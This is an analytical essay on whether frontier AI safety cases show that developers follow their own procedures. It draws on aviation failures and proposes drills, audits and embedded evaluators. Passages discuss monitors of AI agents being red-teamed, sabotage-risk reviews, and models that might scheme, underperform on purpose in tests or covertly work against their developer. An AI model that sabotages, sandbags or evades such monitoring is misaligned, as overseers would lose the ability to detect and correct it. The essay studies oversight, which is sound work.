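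The pilots' criticism of the criteria has some merit. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If that rate held, full compliance would produce about 40 such outcomes in 10,000 approaches, compared with about one at the existing rate of compliance. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They proposed new criteria, but the project's reviewers wanted airlines to try them before the Foundation adopted them.

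The safety benefit of better compliance is also less certain than the report suggests. It estimates that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents, because 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and a go-around could have prevented 83% of the accidents in one study. But the report describes that study as covering only runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and those make up 33% of accidents. If that description is right, going around could prevent 83% of that 33%, or about 27% of all accidents. This is still a large benefit for one decision. However, just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so the crew would have had to go around later, during the landing.

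Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also recommend automatic alerts, which could be the most effective single measure. If an airline adopts looser criteria, fewer approaches will count as unstable, and its compliance rate could rise without any change in how crews fly. The airline will therefore have to recalculate its old figures before judging progress.

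### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, completed about 18 months earlier. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer with long experience of aviation, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

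The safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000, was full of errors and missed the main dangers, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the top-level claim had little reason to look hard for defeaters.

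They also left much of the work unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, reports that 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. Such a case can't support a claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe, because nobody has shown that the open hazards are under control. A reviewer with no knowledge of fuel systems could have found the problem by counting the open and unclassified entries in the hazard list.

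Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". He faulted the military's safety cases for, among other things, routine outsourcing to industry, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that covered only process. A contractor could pass such an audit by holding the required meetings and delivering the documents, even if it never found the most dangerous pipe on the aircraft. In another speech, *“PIPER 25” OIL & GAS UK CONFERENCE* (Judiciary of England and Wales), he described funding cuts and reorganization at the Ministry of Defence as distractions, and attributed the loss to a failure of leadership, culture and priorities.

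This history is a reason to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities he asked for, including that a case be short and "home-grown". An operator that writes its own case is more likely to notice where it differs from daily work.

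The UK government responded to the Nimrod review by creating the Military Aviation Authority and changing how it managed airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority's manual calls for separate evidence that crews follow their orders.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline doesn't need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving upward were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

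Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug on September 18, 2023, so that a supplier could repair rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the bolts to put back and called for a quality inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug the next evening, when none of the workers allowed to do that job were on duty. That same evening, Boeing employees discussing the cabin interior exchanged a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

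On September 20, a quality inspector gave final approval for work to continue in that area. She told investigators that this involved checking that others had signed for each step of the rivet repair, not looking at the aircraft. Work on the plug was not among those steps because no one had recorded its removal. By then, other workers had covered the plug with the cabin wall.

#### Competence or adherence

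The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug, so it couldn't determine whether that person knew the rule. Most of its evidence points to a lack of competence. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing trained door workers on the job without a list of tasks they had to master. The worker with about 25 years' experience with 737 doors was on leave on the days the plug was opened and closed. The other door workers investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with those doors, and none had ever opened a plug.

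Some evidence also concerns whether staff followed procedures. Before anyone opened the plug, someone wrote in the production log that a removal would need a record first. At least one person therefore knew the rule, and colleagues could read the entry, but the work went ahead without the record. Most of the production staff interviewed did not describe the pressure to meet deadlines as undue, but they were a small sample. The NTSB planned a wider survey of safety culture, but a long work stoppage at Boeing prevented it.

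An executive estimated that the share of Boeing employees with more than ten years' experience had also fallen from nearly half to 25–30% over a decade. A British nuclear operator would have had to assess the risk of this change, but Boeing did not.

#### Warnings about the removal process

Boeing and the FAA had received many signs that workers struggled with the removal instruction.

| Sign of trouble with the instruction | Period | Number |
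|---|---|---|
| Substantial revisions by Boeing | 2013–2023 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance issues that referred to it | 2018–2023 | 16 |
| Quality alerts to staff about it | 2020–2023 | 12 |
| Employee reports about it | January 2019–April 2024 | 35 |
| FAA audit findings at the factory that referred to it | October 2022–September 2023 | 0 of 68 |

Some of the employee reports came after the accident, and several figures cover more than one production line. Even so, the last row contrasts sharply with the others. FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at the factory that year and recorded findings under broad headings such as manufacturing process control. The FAA's systems for planning audits could not identify repeated problems with a single procedure. The FAA also generally destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

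Boeing had all the usual approvals. The FAA had approved its quality manual, audited its quality system in June 2023, and accepted each of its corrections to the removal process. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's voluntary safety management system in 2020, but that system was not yet fully in use on the 737 production line, and none of the 15 production staff investigators asked could explain what one was. Boeing opened a risk assessment of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when workers opened the plug three months later. According to CBS News, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA.

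Boeing could not have learned from its own records how often workers skipped the removal record. In January 2024, a review found 62 documented occasions since 2018 on which somebody had opened or removed a door plug. Every one had a removal record, but such a search would not normally find an opening without one, and at least one such opening occurred, on the accident aircraft. To measure compliance, Boeing would have needed independent evidence that a plug had been open, such as a photograph, a tool log or a physical check of the bolts.

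After the accident, the FAA grounded the 737-9 fleet until airlines had checked the bolts. The order covered 171 aircraft, and the 169 with completed checks on both plugs had all their bolts. Missing bolts were rare, so sampling a few finished aircraft would probably not have found the fault. If one aircraft in 170 had the fault, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 12% chance of including it.

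Boeing has since revised the instruction, and new door workers must perform each task ten times under supervision. Only staff who have completed extra training may start a removal. These measures should improve competence, although Boeing had revised the instruction many times before without solving the problem. The NTSB wants Boeing to check whether its corrections work, and wants the FAA to track repeated failures of the same process.

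Boeing and its supplier have also designed a plug that depends less on anyone creating a record. Its bolts hang from cords when workers take them out, so it is easy to see if one hasn't been put back. Two additional catches hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing, and workers must engage the catches before they can fit the cabin wall. In May 2025 the design still needed certification, and Boeing expected to start installing it in new aircraft in 2026.

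## Why frontier AI sketches leave the premise unargued

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers collect evidence about their staff partly because regulators require it. Researchers writing safety case sketches for frontier AI faced no such requirement. They mostly assumed that developers follow their own procedures and gave no argument for it, especially where following a procedure would cost the developer money. There are several possible reasons for this, some of them good.

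### Unfinished research by outsiders

The simplest explanation is that the sketches are research on how to structure an argument. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like their 2024 illustration would be "sufficient or sound", even for near-term systems. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know how to argue robustly that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can write a full and correct safety case.

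The AI Security Institute acknowledges the gap most clearly in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, its web page about the template by Goemans and colleagues. It describes the template as a proof of concept that covers only some of the relevant arguments, and says that a full case for a current system might also argue that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and that staff have the right knowledge and training. The institute therefore knew that this part was missing and left it for later.

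This explains why the sketches are incomplete, but not why they leave out this part in particular. A sketch can state a claim in one line and leave the evidence blank, as the debate sketch does for some technical claims. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also give examples of open problems, such as which notation to use and whether models might underperform on purpose in tests, but none concerns the developer's conduct.

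Most of these researchers also work outside AI companies and can't cite a company's response times or internal audits. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on frontier AI safety cases, two of which are company frameworks. Of the other 11, only Anthropic's set of sketches comes from a developer. The rest come from the AI Security Institute, other research organizations and independent researchers.

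But Anthropic offered no better evidence about how its hypothetical developer would behave, and DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only a short paragraph on human oversight. Outsiders can also ask for evidence that they can't obtain themselves. Goemans and colleagues, none of whom worked at a developer, proposed independent review and audits to show that testers do their job, and they could have asked for records of shutdown drills too.

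Feakins and colleagues criticize the same template for attaching evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. This branch of the template relies on the developer's revision and emergency protocols. The missing argument would have to support the organizational premise that a company with an emergency protocol will use it.

### Inability arguments and the dispute over capability

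Inability arguments seem to need the premise less. If a model can't help with an attack, staff who ignore an alert don't change that. The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It expects confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach the danger thresholds, and developers to then need further arguments, such as ones about safeguards.

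This explanation doesn't apply to the sketch by Clymer and colleagues, which relies on safeguards from the start. It also no longer applies to some of the most capable models, such as OpenAI's Astra.

Researchers disagree about whether the premise matters more or less as models improve. Feakins and colleagues criticize *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) for implying that arguments from organizational and training culture are relevant only to "low-capability systems". They suggest that more capable systems are more likely to need a safe organization around them, because their risks are catastrophic and their workings opaque.

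Their reading may be too harsh. They quote only the phrase "low-capability systems", and Hilton and colleagues focus mainly on how safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and meet their commitments. Three of the paper's four authors also helped write the institute's summary of it, which doesn't limit organizational arguments to weak systems but doesn't discuss those arguments either. The institute's page on the template is similarly ambiguous. It mentions safety culture when describing a full case for a current system, and discusses safeguards and deceptive models when describing more capable systems.

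Hilton and colleagues may have meant that a good safety culture and ordinary tests are *sufficient* only for weak systems. That is probably true, and a good culture could still be *necessary* for strong ones. If they meant this, the two sides barely disagree.

If Hilton and colleagues meant that stronger systems don't need such arguments, Feakins and colleagues have the better case. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff fail to follow a safety procedure 5% of the time. If a lapse with a weak model leads to serious harm one time in 1,000, lapses add 0.00005 to the risk. If a lapse with a stronger model leads to serious harm one time in five, lapses add 0.01, which is 200 times as much. To reduce the added risk to 0.00005, staff would have to fail no more than once in 4,000 times.

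More capable models may also make it harder for staff to do their part. Habli and colleagues note that human oversight can fail in an organization where people don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decisions. Disagreeing is presumably harder when the system is usually right.

This argument has a limit, because a sufficiently dangerous model might cause harm even if everyone followed the procedures. If the chance of serious harm were 19% with perfect adherence and 20% without it, more reliable staff would barely reduce the risk. The developer would need much better safeguards or have to stop using the model.

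### Governance left to the framework

Another explanation is that governance belongs in the developer's frontier safety framework, not in a case about one system. Frameworks set out who decides. For example, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and to a board committee on safety and security.

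Putting the rules in another document doesn't show that anyone follows them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, describes how Google offered an updated version of its Deep Think model and pointed to tests of the earlier version. In a follow-up statement, Google said additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Documentation that Google released a week later suggested that the update ran on an entirely new model. The model may well have been safe, but outsiders who relied on Google's first answer would have been looking at the wrong tests.

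Buhl and colleagues write that a framework could form the basis of a safety case, which might argue, for example, that the developer has put in place the safeguards it promised. They don't treat the framework as a substitute for the argument, and the case would still have to justify the framework itself. A developer could reasonably write one argument about its organization and refer to it in every safety case, but none of the sketches refers to such an argument.

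### No regulator and little history

Feakins and colleagues point out that laws and standards help determine what a safety case must show in other industries. British regulations from 1992 require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and carmakers have an international safety standard. Frontier AI has no equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most AI risk management standards predate frontier systems and deal with narrower ones.

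No regulator can send a safety case back because it lacks evidence that staff will follow procedures. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful for now in companies' internal decisions. The reader may be the executive who would have to withdraw the model, and an employee might hesitate to question in writing whether that executive would do it. But researchers wrote detailed arguments about capability tests and red teams without a regulator requiring them.

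The sketches also had little operating history to cite. An airline can search thousands of flights for broken rules, whereas OpenAI first paused parts of its development over safety in 2026, according to Fortune. A short record would show little even if it were perfect. If a company had faced five independent decisions to stop and followed its procedure every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

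The lack of a track record was a better excuse in 2024 than it is now. Researchers can now draw on the pauses, break-ins and late notifications of 2026, although much of that record counts against the premise. Some evidence also doesn't require a long history, as the early assessment for Hinkley Point C showed.

### Incentives and time pressure

The least flattering explanation is that developers have reasons not to document their own weaknesses. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this argument about frontier safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extreme risks from advanced AI, but they don't speak for the whole institute.

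Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. The companies also tended to write as if their tests were conclusive. DeepMind, for instance, described its safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it could only mean models it had *assessed* as posing them. Collman and colleagues contrast this with mature industries, where companies assume they have probably missed something important and prepare for it.

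They suspect that these omissions are deliberate. In their view, an honest estimate of the total risk would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether AI companies should exist at all. Developers have a similar incentive to leave the organizational premise unargued. If they publish how often their staff miss deadlines, critics and lawyers can quote the figures, a risk they avoid by citing only their written policy.

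Developers have an incentive to leave the premise unargued, but that can't explain why outside researchers with no product to protect left the same gap. Developers have also published embarrassing facts about themselves, including Anthropic's accidental training on reasoning text and OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Collman and colleagues infer the motive mostly from the incentive, and they reviewed frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised. Their argument is better at showing why outsiders should check a developer's claims than at explaining why a particular sketch leaves the premise unargued.

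Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases when they are most needed. If a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he puts its chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case below 20%. Such a case might have to show that the company's AI has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. To make one, the company would have to protect its models against the most capable states and show that they were not scheming, or could do little harm if they were. He thinks four years is probably too short for this.

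Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without such a case. A pause could last many years and would take the company out of the race. He thinks that a company notably more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the risks they create.

If he is right, better drafting won't fill the gap in the sketches, because a safety case that relies on the company stopping when the argument fails would rest on a false premise, whatever the company's written policy. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to narrow its commitment to pause fits his prediction. OpenAI's pauses that year show that a company will accept delays of days or weeks, but his prediction is about delays of years.

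Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's further objection that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe has little reason to look for colleagues who ignore alerts. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. Good practice requires this, but the Nimrod case shows that people can produce a safety case without doing it.

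### Whether the comparison with other industries is fair

Nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to refine their procedures, and their technology changes slowly. An analyst estimating how often operators will misuse a valve can draw on many years of experience with similar valves. AI developers may replace a model within months, and they often revise their procedures too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also notes that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI.

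In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies won't transfer. Much of this literature concerns weapons and treaties, so it supports comparing the fields in general more than it supports copying how reactor operators manage their staff.

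It would be unfair to expect an AI developer to produce precise error rates like those in a nuclear safety analysis, because the tasks change too often and even nuclear analysts disagree widely about the rates. It would also be unfair to expect a complete list of the ways a new model could fail.

But a developer can check many claims about staff without understanding why the model behaved as it did, such as whether someone answered an alert within 30 minutes or who had access to an unfiltered version. Rapid change makes this evidence more important, because staff have less time to get used to each procedure and last year's records become less informative. Operators can also learn from failures that nobody predicted. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into documented ones, which managers must explicitly accept or plan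 to reduce.

Researchers justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in older, safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues point out that anyone who concludes that none of the methods behind those safety cases suit AI must also give up this justification.

### What excuses a sketch and what excuses a decision

A sketch that leaves out the premise may mislead other researchers, but a developer that releases a model based on a case with the same omission exposes people to the risk. Several explanations that excuse the omission in a sketch therefore don't excuse it in a case used for a real decision.

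| Explanation | Does it excuse a sketch? | Does it excuse a case used for a real decision? |
|---|---|---|
| It is research on argument structure | Yes, if the author marks the gap | No |
| The authors work outside the developer | Yes for missing data, but not for a missing claim | No, because the developer has the records |
| Inability arguments need it less | Partly | Only while the model is so weak that lapses could do little harm |
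| The framework covers governance | Partly | Only if the case cites evidence that people follow the framework |
| No regulator asks for it | Partly | No, because the risk is the same either way |
| There is little operating history | Yes in 2024, less so now | No, but the developer can make a narrower claim |
| The developer has an incentive to leave it out | No | No |

Outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't tell whether DeepMind had published it only as research or relied on it to deploy the model. Covering oversight in a short paragraph is forgivable in research. But if DeepMind relied on the case for deployment, someone needed to check first that the oversight existed and worked.

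## Evidence that could support the premise at an AI developer

A developer that relies on its own oversight could argue for that oversight as carefully as it argues for the safety of its models. It could start by adapting the one-month promise in claim C2.1, making it stricter by counting from when the fault begins: "The developer corrects any safeguard fault within 30 days of its start." An example of such a fault is a filter that stops covering some customers after a software update.

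### An argument for a 30-day correction

The developer could break this claim into five sub-claims, with invented time limits:

- Top-level claim: The developer corrects any safeguard fault within 30 days of its start.
  - Detection: staff find the fault within 10 days.
  - Staffing: qualified people start work on it within one more day, at any time of year.
  - Authority: the engineer on duty can restrict access to the model without asking anyone.
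  - Repair: staff complete a repair that works within a further 19 days.
  - Independence: the other four sub-claims hold just as well in the weeks before a product launch.

Each needs its own evidence, and each has an obvious defeater.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Faults that a separate team plants without warning, and how long staff take to find each one | The team plants only the kinds of fault it already knows about |
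| Staffing | The required posts compared with the people in them, and response times at nights and weekends | The same three people handle every fault, so two faults at once would overwhelm them |
| Authority | A written delegation, and a log of every time an engineer used it | Nobody has ever used it against a manager's wishes |
| Repair | A new test by people who did not make the repair, and a count of faults that return | Staff fix the symptom and leave the cause |
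| Independence | Correction times before launches compared with those at other times | Managers reclassify faults as minor when a launch is near, so the faults never enter the figures |

The evidence on detection will probably be the weakest, because a developer can't plant a fault that nobody has imagined. The developer can partly make up for this by searching old records whenever it finds a new kind of fault, to see when that fault began. At Anthropic, such a search would have produced evidence against the sub-claim, since its filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

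A developer's own report that it fixed a problem is not enough to support the repair sub-claim. For example, OpenAI reported fixes after METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring, but they had not verified those fixes, so a reviewer would need the results of a second test to accept the sub-claim.

An average can hide a failure of independence. Suppose a developer had 60 faults in a year and corrected 58 on time, or 97%. If both late corrections were among the eight faults that arose just before a launch, the rate for those eight was 75%. The developer should report the rate just before launch separately from the rate for the rest of the year, and an outsider should check how it classified the faults it left out.

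The developer also has to combine the sub-claims. If detection, staffing, authority and repair each fail at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 4%, even if the failures tend to happen together. This limit is cautious, but the developer can use it without showing that the steps are independent. The developer still needs good evidence for each 1% figure.

### How much drills can prove

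If staff fail a drill with probability *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of *n* drills without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at the 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
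| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

At one drill a week, a developer would need almost six years to reach 299 drills, and it would probably have changed the procedure several times by then. One failure in 30 drills would raise the upper bound to about 15%, and the developer would then need about 473 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it down to 1%. Drills are therefore most useful for short tasks that staff can practise often, such as answering an alert or restricting access. Few companies could rehearse a whole 30-day correction more than a few times a year.

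The calculation also depends on drills resembling real faults. If managers announce a drill in advance, everyone will be at work, including the best engineers. The company loses no sales by restricting access to a pretend product, so a perfect record in drills is weak evidence of what people do when following the rule would mean losing sales.

Suppose staff fail 0.1% of the time on ordinary days but 20% of the time just before a launch. A developer that held 299 drills on ordinary days would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would learn nothing about the failure rate before launches. With just 14 unannounced drills, all just before launches, it would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, provided that staff felt the usual pressure. It could create some of that pressure by actually restricting access for a small share of customers for an hour. This would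 be good evidence partly because customers would dislike it.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Outside reviewers have already examined some claims about what happens inside an AI company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Both reviews are mainly about the models, but METR had to rely on many statements about Anthropic's practices.

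| What Anthropic stated | What METR had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It marked every redaction in the 2025 report | Both versions of the report | Checked |
| Its answers to a checklist about training and testing were accurate | An interview with one employee who had not seen the answers | Partly checked; no substantial inconsistencies |
| Training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning text | Anthropic's answer, then a request for details | Anthropic looked again and corrected its answer |
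| Its estimates of the computing power behind its models were sound | An explanation of the method | Taken on trust |
| Staff had reported no breaches of policy related to sabotage | Anthropic's statement | Taken on trust |
| Staff had reviewed the 4% of training environments that an automated scan missed | Private correspondence | Taken on trust |
| None of 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic's own system card | Checked; METR found the wording somewhat overstated |

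METR got the most useful result by asking for details about reasoning text. Anthropic had no obvious reason to mislead METR, since it corrected its first answer itself and revised its report. But that first answer was wrong, and a reviewer who had accepted the completed checklist would have repeated the error.

Asking a company questions works only if it knows the answers or can find them. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, but its March review does not mention the larger error that exposed that model's reasoning text during training. Anthropic disclosed that error later. A direct test of the training software could have found it even if nobody at the company suspected it.

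Five of the 16 people in the staff survey first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to be able to soon, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much without a fuller description of the process. A developer that uses staff opinion as evidence should publish the first answers along with the final ones.

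METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had tested Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents by attacking them for three weeks. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. The test is better evidence that the monitoring works than any interview could be, though it doesn't show what staff do after an alert. The monitoring also covered only 10% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and METR recommended expanding it to nearly all use.

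### Assurance levels and compliance audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from assessing mainly one system to examining the whole organization. At the fourth level, they can rule out the possibility that the company deceived them in a way that materially changed the result.

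The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, with more access to private information and less reliance on company statements. They do not think the third and fourth levels are feasible yet. For the 30-day claim, a first-level auditor might accept the developer's summary of its correction times, while a second-level auditor might select faults from the original logs and interview the people who repaired them.

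Their proposed audits would cover compliance with safety frameworks, since auditors would compare a company's practices with its own stated policies as well as with regulations and industry practice. Audit findings would also state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, an audit of Anthropic's three-month testing schedule would have expired on the day the company extended it to six months.

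### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see how people behave on ordinary days, which a periodic audit mostly misses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments as one of their possible tasks.

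Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access under the company's programme. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but it can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. METR's position is considerably better than during the March review, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication.

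OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

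None of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This seems right for the first phase. A second project planned with Transluce for early 2027 would come closest to such a check, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce can see a decision that went against the product team, it will have some evidence for the independence sub-claim.

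The assessors also have limited access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney von Arx of Nightingale complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

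These limits matter more for the sub-claims about authority and independence than for a test of a model. An engineer whose manager told her to leave a fault until after a launch is unlikely to say so with the company in the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

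### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Eight days after the training incident of September 20, OpenAI set out in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* how it might write safety cases for training. The company argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

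The guidelines deal with staff conduct in more detail than the earlier sketches did. A Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main rules:

- A colleague outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report looking for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
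- The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case and for the response to incidents, and this counts in performance reviews.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to verify the case.

OpenAI mostly sets rules for its own conduct here and does not argue that it will follow them. According to 卜, the safety case has to cover three technical matters: alignment training, containment and monitoring. The rules for staff are outside the case, and the developer does not have to show evidence that people obey them, even though a leader with a veto might never dare to use it.

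Some of the rules would nevertheless produce the missing evidence. After a year, an auditor could count the vetoes, read the dissent reports and see whether the training team changed anything in response. The automatic stop goes further because it works even if everyone is asleep, but it triggers only when an alert goes unacknowledged. In the September incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued for about two and a half hours, so this rule alone would not have stopped it. The run should stop unless somebody shows that the alert is false.

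OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to release. It also said that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions. A safety case could rely on that oversight only if it were certain to happen.

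### What the laws check

Legal duties can produce evidence that a company would not otherwise collect. The table groups the main duties by whether they test documents, conduct or outcomes.

| Rule | Duties that create evidence | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories assign responsibility for severe risks, provide resources, promote a healthy risk culture and report serious incidents | Documents and outcomes, with some evidence of conduct |
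| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, comply with it, report critical safety incidents and protect staff who raise concerns | Documents and outcomes; conduct if somebody investigates |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish their safety practices and report safety incidents | Documents and outcomes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Conduct if auditors sample records of daily work, otherwise documents |

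The EU code comes closest to describing an organization that follows its procedures. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on. Such a survey is useful evidence for the authority sub-claim, although managers may still ignore the concerns staff raise.

SB 53 has the strongest rule on adherence because it legally requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest AI companies, and developers can still rewrite their frameworks. The law also encourages vague promises, since a commitment with no deadline is hard to break.

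Incident reports reveal outcomes only after somebody notices them. California generally allows 15 days from discovery to file a report, and New York will allow 72 hours. A developer that takes two months to discover a break-in can still meet either deadline, so regulators would also need the date the incident began.

These laws may also cover less than a safety case needs. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its Frontier Governance Framework to its released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Faults in research environments, where most of the 2026 break-ins started, could fall outside them.

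Lawsuits may produce more evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal messages that no voluntary evaluator has seen.

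### Cost, confidentiality and independence

Some of this evidence is expensive. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. But a log of the key dates for each fault costs very little and would be more useful for the 30-day claim than most of the expensive evidence.

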